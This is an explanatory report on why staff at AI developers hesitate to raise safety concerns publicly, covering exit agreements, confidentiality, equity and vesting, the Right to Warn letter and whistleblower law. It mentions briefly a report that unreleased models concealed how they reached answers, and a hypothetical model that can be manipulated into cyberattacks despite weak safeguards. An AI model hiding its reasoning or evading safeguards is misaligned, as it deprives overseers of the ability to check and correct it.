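# Why employees of AI companies have been reluctant to speak publicly about safety

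## Who can speak, about what, and what speaking can cost

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers of the most capable general AI models hold much non-public information about what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work. Their employees therefore often learn of a safety problem before anyone outside does. Bullock and Arnold (2025) argue in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that the people who helped create a model are often the only ones who know enough to identify its risks. Yet few of these people have spoken publicly about safety under their own names, and observers disagree about why. Their willingness to speak depends a lot on what they want to say and to whom, how their company pays them, and what it makes them sign.

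### Opinion and disclosure

People often confuse stating an opinion about safety with disclosing a fact, though the two differ in their risks and in their use to a listener. An employee can say "I think this is dangerous" without giving away a secret, but outsiders cannot check the reasons behind that opinion. If the employee says that a model failed a safety test, or that the company broke a commitment, outsiders learn something new that a regulator or reporter can follow up. The employee has usually broken a promise of confidentiality by disclosing it.

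In September 2026 a current Anthropic employee wrote on X that the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade was above 10%. The post, which appears in Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an ‘ill-advised moment’ for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027* (2026), was purely an opinion. Other statements mix opinion with inside information. Jan Leike had co-led a team at OpenAI working to prevent long-term disaster from advanced AI. When he left in May 2024, he gave his judgement that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and also disclosed that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power for its research. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) includes both remarks.

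In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, William Saunders, a former OpenAI safety researcher, defines confidential information as anything non-public about a company. Some of this is trade secrets and other intellectual property, which would help a competitor copy the company's systems. The rest can be awkward for the company without being useful to a rival. Saunders imagines a company whose staff openly tell each other that they do not care whether its AI makes fair decisions. An employee bound by a broad confidentiality agreement could not repeat this outside the company, even though it reveals nothing about how the technology works.

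A failed safety test often falls in that same middle ground, where company rules are least clear. When OpenAI (2026) announced a revised policy for staff with concerns, it distinguished "between raising concerns and revealing company trade secrets" and said that its confidentiality agreements prohibit revealing trade secrets, apart from legally protected disclosures. But the policy itself, OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), lists any unauthorised disclosure of confidential information to third parties as misconduct, with no exception for information that is not a trade secret.

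### The possible audiences

An employee with a concern can take it to a manager, the board, a regulator, an outside evaluator, a journalist or the public. These audiences are listed roughly from most private to most open, and the employee's protection mostly decreases as the audience becomes more open.

OpenAI tells its staff that safety concerns are "often best raised and discussed through normal business channels", which in practice means with managers and colleagues, because judging them takes a lot of context. Anyone uneasy about that can go to the Compliance department, by name or through an anonymous line. If the report is about misconduct, such as fraud or a deliberate breach of a safety policy, an investigator gathers the facts, and OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days and give an update within 30 days. Safety concerns get a lighter review, which OpenAI states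 is not a formal investigation. Compliance checks whether the right people are making the decision with sufficient information, so an employee who thinks those people were fully informed and still decided badly may be told only that the process was followed correctly.

Concerns raised this way reach the board if Compliance escalates them, either to senior leadership and an internal safety group or to the board's safety committee. Anthropic's public policy is narrower. According to AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, the policy covers suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published safety commitments. Anthropic handles other misconduct under separate policies, which it had not published when AIWI wrote.

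Regulators and legislators are the first audience outside the company. OpenAI tells staff that they may always report to an outside authority without notifying the company, and names the US Securities and Exchange Commission, Congress and the California Attorney General among others. Some had already done so when Grassley (2024), a US senator, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, citing a complaint that whistleblowers had filed with the Commission about the company's restrictive agreements.

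An outside evaluator is an independent organisation that a company lets examine its models or records. One example is METR, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI. Evaluators may understand a technical worry better than a regulator would, but they are not a public authority, so an employee who talks to one depends on the company's permission. The limits of that permission came into public dispute in the autumn of 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that the company had told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. OpenAI said all three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The three replied in an open letter that they had worked within the norms of the time, and Engadget's *Fired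 OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* quotes their worry that colleagues "are now unclear on where they stand".

A journalist can offer anonymity and a large readership. In November 2026 the news site Axios, citing more than two dozen sources, reported that some unreleased models had concealed how they reached their answers. Staff of OpenAI and Anthropic were among those giving warnings, and Axios did not name them, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Anonymity was their main protection, since OpenAI, for one, treats leaks to the media as misconduct.

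Employees who speak directly to the public, in a post or an open letter, usually give up their anonymity. OpenAI warns its staff that even in the European Union, the law may protect public disclosure only in limited circumstances.

### Pay and contracts

AI companies pay staff partly in equity, which may be stock that the company hands over later or an option to buy stock at a fixed price. If an employee has an option to buy at $10 a share and the stock rises to $50, the employee gains $40 a share before tax.

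Employees earn their equity over time, through vesting. SmartAsset's *OpenAI Employee Stock Compensation* describes the schedule common among technology companies, though individual OpenAI grants may differ. Vesting takes four years, and nothing vests in the first twelve months. With a grant of 20,000 shares, an employee owns none after 11 months, 5,000 after 12 months, 10,000 after two years, and all of them after four. A researcher who resigns in protest or is dismissed after two years generally loses the other half.

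Vested equity should be safe from this. But a private company's shares have no public market, so staff usually have to wait for a tender offer, a sale that the company arranges for them, to turn their shares into cash. The Chinese financial site 金融界, in *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026), reported that OpenAI had bought back about $7 billion of shares from current and former employees, at a price that valued the company at $852 billion. An earlier offer, in October 2025, came to $6.6 billion. Staff who fear that the company will exclude them from the next offer have a reason to stay on good terms with it, even after they leave. OpenAI has postponed its stock market listing until 2027 at the earliest, so its employees still can't sell their shares on a public market.

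Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, when its roughly 5,300 employees reportedly held $232 billion in equity between them, according to Compton (2026), in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*. That averages about $44 million each, though the average is a poor guide to what a typical employee holds. Employees can sell only 10% of their shares on the first day and another 35% after the first quarterly results, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. After that, most staff must fix the number, price and date of each sale at least 30 days ahead, and many must do so at least 60 days ahead.

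Contracts, as well as pay, can discourage employees from speaking publicly. A confidentiality agreement bars an employee from revealing the company's non-public information. A non-disparagement agreement bars the employee from criticising the company, even with true or public information, so someone who has signed both can say little about the company in public that isn't praise. Companies offer departing employees a separation agreement, which usually includes a release of legal claims. OpenAI's version became notorious in May 2024, when the public learned that departing staff who refused to sign a non-disparagement promise stood to lose vested equity, though the company soon backed down.

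Most US employees also work at will, meaning that either side may end the job at any time for any lawful reason. Punishing an employee for raising a concern, known as retaliation, may be unlawful, but the employee has to show that the concern was the reason for the punishment. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) argue in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that almost no one can prove retaliation in a case like that of a senior OpenAI safety executive whom the company dismissed within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI gave an unrelated reason, which she denies.

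### The Right to Warn letter

Employees first set out these difficulties jointly on 4 June 2024, in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). Thirteen current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the letter, and the four who still worked at OpenAI all withheld their names. The letter argues that AI companies have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. They have only weak obligations to share what they know about the risks of their systems with governments, and none to share it with civil society. Until governments oversee the companies effectively, current and former employees are among the few people who can hold them to account. But broad confidentiality agreements prevent those employees from raising concerns with anyone except the company that may be at fault.

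The signatories also argue that whistleblower law is insufficient, because ordinary protections cover reports of illegal activity and many of the risks that worry the signatories are not yet regulated. Bullock and Arnold give an example. A company's own tests show that its new model, with a little manipulation, will plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure from competitors, the company releases the model with safeguards that staff think are easy to evade, and misdescribes the test results in public. It is uncertain whether any of this breaks the law. If the company then dismissed an employee who had reported the results in confidence to a government agency, that employee might therefore have no legal remedy.

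California's general whistleblower law protects reports of illegal acts, while New York's can also protect reports of a serious and specific risk to public health or safety, according to Whistleblowing International Network's *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees*. A federal bill to protect reports of AI dangers was still pending in November 2026.

The signatories made four demands of the companies. Saunders, a signatory, later explained what kind of information each demand was meant to let people disclose.

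| Demand | Information | Audience |
|---|---|---|
| No agreements against risk-related criticism, and no interference with vested equity or other vested benefits because of it | Opinions and public facts | Anyone |
| A verifiably anonymous process for raising concerns | Confidential information related to the concern | The board, regulators and an expert independent organisation |
| A culture of open criticism | The same, without trade secrets and other intellectual property | The public as well as the bodies above |
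| No retaliation for going public after other processes have failed | All confidential information related to the concern | The public, as a last resort |

The last demand is the most far-reaching, but the signatories accept that once an adequate anonymous process exists, employees should try it first. Saunders gives the example of an employee who reports a concern, gets no reply within a 30-day deadline, and then talks to a reporter while revealing as little as possible. He does not defend an employee who ignores a working process and posts the company's intellectual property in a rant.

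OpenAI answered that it already had an anonymous hotline and a safety committee that included board members, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). That met part of the second demand, but both were internal, and the signatories had also asked for a way to raise concerns outside the company. Joshua Achiam, then a research scientist at OpenAI, objected on different grounds. He wrote in a post quoted by TIME that safety work depends on colleagues trusting one another to keep confidences, and that the letter was "a massive crack in that foundation". His point has force, since people who expect a leak write less down and say less in meetings, but it is weaker when the company's leadership is the problem. Hammond, in *The Open Letter*, complained that the signatories had focused too much on legal protection and too little on the dangers, though their main argument was that they were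 not free to describe those dangers in detail.

### The competing explanations

A few people have spoken publicly, and the question is why more have not. Leike criticised OpenAI by name before the letter appeared, and in September 2026 an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

One explanation is that employees have promised not to speak and fear the consequences of breaking that promise. Another is that they could lose equity or the chance to sell it. A third is that they fear being fired and damaging their careers in a small industry. A fourth is loyalty and social pressure, including pluralistic ignorance, in which many people privately share a worry but each wrongly thinks that few others do. A competing view is that most employees were never silenced, because they are not especially alarmed or can already say what they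 think.

Contractual and financial pressures can also act together. Saunders had signed a non-disparagement agreement to keep the right to sell his equity. OpenAI later told him that it did not intend to enforce the agreement, but he still told TIME that by giving an interview he "might never be able to access vested equity worth millions of dollars".

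## The explanation from contracts

Until May 2024, an OpenAI employee who resigned could lose equity they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. Those who agreed also had to keep the promise secret, so they could not explain their silence. There is no public evidence that another AI company went this far, and the case that contracts kept employees silent rests largely on what OpenAI did.

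### OpenAI's exit papers

The terms became public after two leaders of OpenAI's work on long-term safety, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in the same week. Sutskever, the chief scientist, left with a warm message about the company, while Leike at first wrote only "I resigned." Outsiders wondered why former employees said so little. The Vox journalist Kelsey Piper gave a reason on 17 May in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024). She reported that she had seen an exit agreement that barred former staff from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and even from admitting that the agreement existed.

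OpenAI gave employees equity in the form of units, a contractual right to share in its future profits. Under the paperwork that employees signed on joining, the company would cancel those units if a departing employee did not sign a "general release" within 60 days. The phrase normally means a release of legal claims, and few employees seem to have given it much thought. They found out what OpenAI meant by it only when they left and the company sent them the release, with a letter repeating that they had to sign within 60 days "in order to retain such Units".

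That release covered more than legal claims. The person signing promised not to make disparaging statements about OpenAI to any third party "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation", and the promise had no end date. They also promised to keep the terms secret "now and forever", and accepted liability for all damages OpenAI incurred if they broke these promises. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong that reproduces these clauses, notes that the damages could in principle exceed everything a person owned.

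It was hard to know how much the clause covered. Suppose a former employee joins an outside evaluator and finds that OpenAI's newest model does worse than a rival's on a safety test. Publishing the result would hurt OpenAI's reputation, but the former employee might not have "calculated" it to do so. A cautious person could decide that publishing wasn't worth the risk.

Employees also had little time to get advice. In a second story, on 22 May, Vox published the documents and described two cases in which employees had seven days to sign, although the letter allowed 60. When one employee asked for another week, OpenAI replied that the agreement had to be signed within seven days. It told another, who wanted two more weeks, that not signing "could impact your equity". Most people gave in to the pressure and signed.

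After one former employee refused the first version and went to a lawyer, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his units and told him instead that he could not take part in future tender offers unless he signed. He would have kept his units but had no way to turn them into money. OpenAI could have done this and still said truthfully that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity.

OpenAI drew these powers from the incorporation documents of the entity that held staff equity. The documents gave it "sole and absolute discretion" to reduce to zero the vested equity of anyone it dismissed, and complete discretion over who could sell in a tender offer. Altman signed them on 10 April 2023. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, and the head of personnel signed the letter with the 60-day condition. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, signed the non-disparagement agreement.

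### The reversal

Altman apologised on X the day after Piper's first story. He wrote that OpenAI had never clawed back vested equity and never would, and said of the provision, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Kwon told staff that the provision had existed since 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. Altman and other executives took questions about it at a staff meeting on 22 May, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024).

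The signatures don't prove that Altman knew about the clause, since executives sign long documents without reading every line. But a California employment lawyer told Vox that threatening to claw back vested equity was "egregious and unusual", which makes it harder to believe that nobody senior had noticed the clause in five years. Fortune (2025) reported that Todor Markov, a former employee, later alleged in a court declaration that Altman had lied to staff about how much he knew. The dispute bears more on Altman's honesty than on whether the agreements kept employees quiet, because an employee with seven days to sign could not have guessed that the chief executive would later disown the threat.

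In a memo to former employees on 23 May, which CNBC saw, OpenAI said it would not cancel anyone's vested units, whether or not they had signed, and would drop the non-disparagement terms from its standard exit papers. It also released former employees from those terms, except in "mutual" agreements, where OpenAI had also promised not to criticise the employee. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) therefore described the release as covering a majority of past employees.

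OpenAI told some people that it was "releasing" them from the non-disparagement provision, but told others only that it "does not intend to enforce" the agreement, which left it room to enforce the agreement later. Beth Barnes, a former employee who became head of research at METR, pointed out that changes to her agreement had to be in writing and signed by both sides, so an email from OpenAI may not have been enough. Another former employee noticed that the release did not cover the promise of secrecy, and asked OpenAI's permission before telling anyone about it.

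Piper doubted critics' suspicion that OpenAI had quietly left out the people who worried it most. She wrote in the comments on the LessWrong post that about half a dozen former employees she had spoken to before the release had all since been freed, as had many others. People who had signed before 2019 did not always get the email but could get a release by asking. The only exceptions she knew of were mutual agreements. She counted Sutskever's among them, and thought that those of the former OpenAI staff who now lead Anthropic were probably mutual too.

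| Term | Before the reversal | After May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Vested equity | At risk unless the leaver signed within 60 days | OpenAI promised never to cancel it |
| Non-disparagement | For life | Dropped from standard papers, with former staff released unless the promise was mutual |
| Secrecy about the agreement | For life | Unclear for some former staff |
| Tender offers | OpenAI could exclude anyone | No promise in the memo to give up this power |
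| Confidentiality agreed on joining | Binding | Still binding |

### Refusing and signing

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in OpenAI's governance division, resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. He and his wife decided that his freedom to speak was worth more to them than the equity, and he told OpenAI that he could not sign the agreement because he thought the policy unethical. In replies to a LessWrong post by simeon_c, he estimated that the equity was about 85% of his family's net worth. Wikipedia's *Daniel Kokotajlo (researcher)* puts its value at about $2 million. He was able to keep his vested equity after OpenAI reversed the policy, but he had expected to lose it when he refused to sign.

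Even after his sacrifice, he would not have been completely free to speak, because he was still bound by the confidentiality obligations he had accepted on joining. He also wrote that he wasn't sure yet what he wanted to say, which shows how well the timing of the papers suited OpenAI. Employees had to decide whether to give up their freedom to criticise in exchange for money before they knew whether they would need it. Someone with mild doubts would sensibly take the money, and if those doubts grew over the next few years, they would already have given up that freedom.

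Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had dismissed, also refused to sign the exit papers. According to the blogger Zvi's *OpenAI #8*, Aschenbrenner said he was just short of the date on which his first equity would vest, and that OpenAI offered him the equity, worth close to a million dollars, if he signed. This was closer to an ordinary bargain than what Kokotajlo faced, because Aschenbrenner had not yet earned the equity.

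Saunders, who left OpenAI in February 2024, signed the agreement. When readers on LessWrong asked why he had quit, he answered "no comment". After the reversal he signed the Right to Warn letter and spoke to TIME, though he still feared for his equity. His case fits the contract explanation well, since he knew much the same things before and after, and spoke only once the legal threat had receded. But by then he also had former colleagues speaking alongside him and reporters who wanted to listen, so the release may not be the only reason he spoke.

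### How many people the papers silenced

*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated from an incomplete list of former staff that more than 500 people might have signed non-disparagement agreements. That figure is closer to an upper limit than a count, because several people on the list replied that they had never signed, and some said OpenAI had never asked them to. When the post appeared, only five people had publicly confirmed that OpenAI had released them from their agreements.

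Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher whom the company had released from the agreement, gave reasons why so few people had spoken publicly. Some still feared retaliation by other means, and some were taking time to decide what to say. Others did not want to join a public controversy, and most were not inclined to disparage a former employer anyway. Hilton thought the agreement's effect depended on how bound by it each person had felt. Some may have felt very constrained, while others may never have noticed the clause.

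Barnes had signed the agreement but assumed that the clause could not cover reasonable, factual criticism. She wrote that it had almost certainly never occurred to her that OpenAI could take back her equity or stop her from selling it, and that she could not recall fear of a financial penalty ever affecting a decision. The agreement probably did influence her, though, because she wanted a reputation for keeping her word so that AI companies would trust her with confidential information. She also listed ordinary confidentiality agreements among the biggest obstacles to safety criticism, since they already rule out any criticism based on what a person saw inside the company.

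Barnes is one person, and her later work depended on the companies' cooperation, so others may have reacted differently. Her account still suggests that other clauses sometimes mattered more than the most notorious one.

### Anthropic and other companies

In late June 2024 Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, alleged that Anthropic had also asked employees to sign non-disparagement agreements and keep them secret. He said he was relying on private information he could not share. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on the forum within days that the company had never tied non-disparagement to vested equity. He confirmed that it had put such terms in its severance agreements by default and in some employment contracts outside the United States, but said it had been removing them since 1 June. He said that anyone who had signed was free to say so, and that Anthropic regretted that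 some agreements had been unclear about this. He also said the company would not enforce the terms against people who raised safety concerns.

The answer confirms a good part of the allegation, though Anthropic's terms were much milder. An employee who refused to sign would have lost the severance payment but kept everything already earned. As with OpenAI, however, outsiders could not tell whether a former employee who said nothing critical was content or had promised to keep quiet. Anthropic began removing the terms two weeks after Piper's first story, which suggests that publicity about one company can change the contracts of another.

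Much less is public about contracts at Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. One former employee of both OpenAI and Google's parent company, Alphabet, wrote that he had never been under a non-disparagement agreement. He had a time-limited non-solicitation clause with Alphabet, which typically stops former employees from recruiting the company's staff or soliciting its customers. Neel Nanda, who worked at Google DeepMind when he signed the Right to Warn letter, said that he had nothing to warn about at his current or former employers and wanted every company held to a higher standard. Neither remark is strong evidence of what other staff signed, and if their agreements were secret too, a lack of complaints would not be reassuring.

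### Confidentiality after the reversal

OpenAI's reversal let former employees give opinions and discuss public facts again, but they still could not reveal what they had learned at work. Every employee accepts a confidentiality agreement on joining, and at OpenAI it still applies after they leave.

The Right to Warn letter appeared less than two weeks after the release and contained few revelations. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that Kokotajlo made only one specific complaint in the accompanying press coverage. He said some employees believed that Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. The signatories may have had little more to say, or, as Platformer suggested, their confidentiality agreements may have stopped them from saying it. An outsider can't tell which is true, and neither can a regulator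 who doesn't already know what to ask for.

Breaking confidentiality could also put equity at risk. When the letter appeared, Hilton wrote that OpenAI had threatened in its joining agreements to take away employees' vested equity if it fired them for "cause", which included breaching confidentiality. He gave OpenAI credit for withdrawing the threat, but said that employees who disclosed information might still fear being fired and sued for damages. OpenAI's promise never to take away vested equity is broad enough to cover dismissals, but OpenAI first made it in a public statement and a memo, while its powers to take equity were in signed legal documents.

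People also tend to read confidentiality agreements more strictly than a lawyer would. One commenter on Kokotajlo's case had met many people under such agreements, and observed that they were uncomfortable judging what was allowed and shared almost nothing about the company. Another, who had signed OpenAI agreements at least three times, once to visit the office for a talk, disagreed and saw nothing unreasonable in them. Both could be right, because keeping information confidential is easier for a visitor who has heard one secret than for a researcher who has spent four years inside a company and may find it hard to separate what they learned there from what they think.

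### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, about OpenAI's agreements with employees. The whistleblowers alleged that the non-disparagement terms made no exception for reports to the Commission, and that staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. They alleged that OpenAI had also made employees waive their right to whistleblower awards. These awards can be 10% to 30% of the penalties in a successful case, so the waiver would have removed a large incentive to report. OpenAI responded that its whistleblower policy safeguarded employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms.

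The complaint relied on the Commission's Rule 21F-17, which forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting the Commission about a possible breach of securities law. Enforcing a confidentiality agreement to impede such contact, or threatening to do so, breaks the rule. The Commission does not have to show that anyone stayed silent. In its first case under the rule, in 2015, it fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 for warning staff that they could face discipline if they discussed internal investigations without approval, although it knew of no employee whom the warning had stopped from contacting it. The rule also applies to companies that are not listed on a stock exchange. In 2023 the Commission fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 because its separation agreements made departing staff give up whistleblower awards.

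These precedents made the complaint serious, but a year later the Commission had announced no penalty against OpenAI. Even a successful case would have helped only employees who wanted to tell the Commission that OpenAI had misled its investors about safety. The rule does not cover employees who give the same information to a journalist, or who know of a danger that involves no breach of securities law.

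### Whether the terms were enforceable

The exit agreement might well have failed in court. A contract usually requires each side to give something of value, and OpenAI gave departing staff only the equity they had already earned. The company could have replied that the joining paperwork had made this equity conditional on a general release from the start. But an employee could have answered that nobody would take "general release" to mean a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Barnes said she understood from later legal advice that the whole agreement was probably unenforceable. Hilton added that enforcing one would have looked extremely bad for OpenAI.

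None of this would have done much to reassure an employee with a week to decide. Finding out whether the contract was valid meant risking a lawsuit against a far richer opponent, and because the terms were secret, employees could not easily ask former colleagues what they had done. The threat to exclude people from tender offers was stronger still, because OpenAI could do that without going to court, and anyone excluded would then have had to sue.

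Research on non-compete clauses suggests that contract terms can affect employees' behaviour even when they are unenforceable. These clauses bar employees from moving to a competitor, and some US states, including California, refuse to enforce them. *The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts* (Starr, Prescott and Bishara, 2020) used a national survey of 11,505 people in the US labour force to compare workers with and without non-competes, in states that enforce them and states that do not. Even in states that do not enforce the clauses, workers who had one were less likely to leave their jobs and, when they did leave, less likely to go to a competitor.

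The study found that workers with non-competes searched for jobs and received offers at about the same rate as others, so employers were not avoiding them. But many turned down offers from competitors and gave the non-compete as an important reason, even in states where no court would have upheld it. Workers who thought a lawsuit was likely gave this reason more often.

Employers had not assigned the clauses at random, so workers who had signed them may have differed from the rest in ways the survey missed. Changing jobs also differs from criticising an employer in public. Still, the comparison probably understates the effect of OpenAI's terms. A worker who ignores a void non-compete in California usually gets a new salary, while an OpenAI employee who ignored the exit agreement stood to gain nothing and could lose millions of dollars.

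Explaining the law to people may not be enough to undo this. In a later experiment, Prescott and Starr told some workers whether their non-competes were enforceable. The workers updated their beliefs, but an unenforceable clause still affected whether they would take a new job. Part of the reason may be a wish like Barnes's to be known for keeping her word, since people often feel bound by a promise even if a court wouldn't enforce it.

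### Silence among current staff

The main objection to the contract explanation is that the exit papers were for people who were leaving, while most of those who have kept quiet were still employed. Many of these employees did not know the papers existed, so the threat cannot have deterred them. Piper's first story caused an uproar inside OpenAI because staff had assumed that they could not lose vested equity. The terms did not stop everyone who left, either. Leike published his criticisms within days of resigning, while the terms were still in force.

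The papers could have affected current staff indirectly. An employee worried about safety who saw colleagues leave one after another without criticizing the company might reasonably have concluded that they had seen nothing alarming. The secrecy clause made this mistake more likely, because those who left couldn't explain that they had to stay silent to keep their equity. But this can't explain much of the reluctance after May 2024, when everyone at OpenAI knew about the terms and the company had withdrawn most of them.

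Confidentiality agreements are a better explanation for current staff, because all of them have signed one. But these agreements restrict sharing confidential facts, and employees can express alarm without revealing any. In his reply to the Right to Warn letter, Achiam wrote that staff had always been free to discuss the risks of advanced AI in public, with company leaders' support, as long as they did not share confidential information. Zvi doubted that this was the only limit, because he had noticed how carefully OpenAI employees spoke in public. If he is right, something other than the wording of their contracts made them careful.

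## The explanation from money

An employee who has signed nothing unusual may still keep quiet because most of their wealth depends on the company. Even without OpenAI's exit clause, a researcher who criticised the company's safety record could have lost unvested equity, had trouble selling vested equity, and seen its value fall. These risks come with ordinary technology pay, so they exist even if a company threatens no one and its leaders sincerely want staff to speak freely.

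### How equity discourages criticism

Losing unvested equity costs an employee more the faster the company has grown since they joined. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*, Anthropic's option holders could buy shares at an average price of $2.91. The company sold shares to the public at $83 in November 2026, so an average option would then have gained its holder about $80 per share before tax. A competitor might well hire someone Anthropic had dismissed, but new options usually have an exercise price close to the current value of the shares, so the employee would profit only from the competitor's later growth.

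Vested equity can still be hard to sell. OpenAI's last three tender offers came ten or eleven months apart, so anyone the company excluded from one could wait most of a year for another chance. Vox reported that OpenAI once threatened a former employee with exclusion, but even staff who have never been threatened know that the company decides who may sell. The fear of exclusion is less plausible at Anthropic, whose February 2026 offer was open to current and former employees who had worked there for at least 12 months, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic kicks off share sale for staffers of up to US$6 billion*.

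Public criticism can also lower the value of the equity that the critic and their colleagues hold. Anthropic's staff reportedly held equity worth $232 billion when the company listed, so a 1% fall in the share price would cost them $2.3 billion, or about $440,000 each on average. A researcher might accept that loss personally and still hesitate to impose it on thousands of colleagues. The effect of one person's criticism is hard to measure because share prices move so much for other reasons. On Anthropic's first day of trading, the shares fell 13%, from $111.50 at the open to about $97 at the close, because investors took early gains, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*.

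Some alarming statements may even help a company's share price. If an employee says that AI will soon be powerful enough to threaten humanity, an investor may conclude that it will also be powerful enough to make a lot of money. A report that the company's own model failed a safety test is more likely to worry customers and regulators. If money keeps employees quiet, we would therefore expect them to talk more readily about the dangers of AI in general than about their own employer's failures. Confidentiality agreements would produce the same pattern, so finding it would not show which was responsible.

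### The sums in 2026

Anthropic's option holders had paper gains of $119 billion on 30 September 2026, of which about $73 billion had vested. They would lose the other $46 billion if they left. These figures exclude restricted stock, which is shares that employees receive once they meet certain conditions. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* reports that Anthropic still had $23.7 billion of expense to record for such awards at the end of June, over about two years on average.

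A typical employee's stake is less clear, because the company's filing does not show how much each employee holds. Hill, a marketplace for private-company shares, estimated that 598 employees other than the founders would hold at least $100 million each. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*, put the number at 400 or more. Hill also estimated that about 5,100 employees, or 96% of the staff, each held more than $1 million, according to Tiền Phong's *Mỹ*. The research firm Sacra, which counted only vested equity, estimated that roughly 2,800 current and former employees each had at least $1 million. All of these numbers come from models, and Reuters could not verify Hill's or Sacra's.

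The value of an employee's equity depends more on when they joined than on their rank. Options that Anthropic granted up to 2023 had an average exercise price of 52 cents, so an assistant who joined then may hold more than a senior researcher who joined in 2026. The employees who have seen the most of the company's history therefore tend to have the most money in it.

Before Anthropic listed, staff at both companies could turn equity into cash mainly through tender offers. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) puts the total they had cashed out by June 2026 at $14 billion. *OpenAI-Aktie* (Walter, 2026) gives the valuations behind OpenAI's offers. The Anthropic sale in the table is apparently the one that opened in February.

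| Completed | Company | Shares sold | Company valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | OpenAI | $1.5 billion | $157 billion |
| October 2025 | OpenAI | $6.6 billion | $500 billion |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | $4.66 billion | About $350 billion |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | $7 billion | $852 billion |

Anthropic employees who sold in April received $25.91 a share, less than a third of what the public paid seven months later. Their colleagues could see how much money selling early had cost them. Andrew Benson, Hill's chief executive, told CNN that few people leave Anthropic, since they understand what they would be giving up. Benson's business depends on interest in private shares, and he was talking only about leaving, but an employee who expects to lose their job for speaking out has the same money to consider.

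OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026, but Altman said in September that going public that year would be inadvisable. Until it lists, the company controls which employees can sell their shares and when.

### A worked example

A hypothetical employee has $2 million in vested equity that they cannot yet sell and $3 million in unvested equity. The probabilities below are also invented.

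Suppose first that the company has an exit clause like OpenAI's, and the employee resigns. They lose the unvested $3 million whatever they sign. If they refuse to promise silence, they also risk losing all $2 million of their vested equity.

Now suppose that there is no such clause, and the employee criticises the company while still working there. They think this carries a 30% chance of dismissal, which would cost them the unvested equity, and a 10% chance that the company will shut them out of future sales, which would make the vested equity worthless to them. The expected cost is:

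0.30 × $3 million + 0.10 × $2 million = $0.9 million + $0.2 million = $1.1 million

| Reform | Cost it removes | Cost that remains |
|---|---|---|
| The company drops the exit clause | The $2 million at risk for a leaver who refuses to sign | $1.1 million for someone who speaks while employed, $0.2 million for someone who has left |
| The company guarantees everyone equal access to sales, or lists its shares | $0.2 million | $0.9 million for someone who speaks while employed |
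| The law fully prevents dismissal for speaking | $0.9 million | $0.2 million |

OpenAI's reversal in May 2024, the reform in the top row, did not change the expected cost for people who stayed. For them the largest cost is the chance of dismissal. A law that only halved that chance, to 15%, would save this employee $0.45 million, more than twice as much as a stock market listing would.

Vesting $1 million of the equity earlier would reduce the expected cost only from $1.1 million to $0.9 million, because the employee would have less to lose from dismissal but more to lose from exclusion. A drop in the share price matters even less, unless it is severe. The employee's criticism would have to reduce the value of the whole $5 million by 18% to cost as much as the risk of dismissal.

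The example overstates the loss from dismissal, because the employee would have had to work for years to earn the $3 million and could spend those years earning money elsewhere. But it omits lost salary and damage to the employee's career. It also counts every dollar equally, whereas a person with a mortgage and no savings may care far more about the first million than about the fifth. The result depends heavily on the assumed 30% chance of dismissal. Someone who put the chance at 5% would face an expected loss from dismissal of $0.15 million, which a worried and well-paid researcher might accept.

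Even a small expected loss can keep someone quiet, though, because speaking usually earns them no money. Whistleblower awards are an exception, but they cover only some kinds of wrongdoing. The employee alone bears the cost of a warning that benefits the public.

### Stock options and whistleblowing

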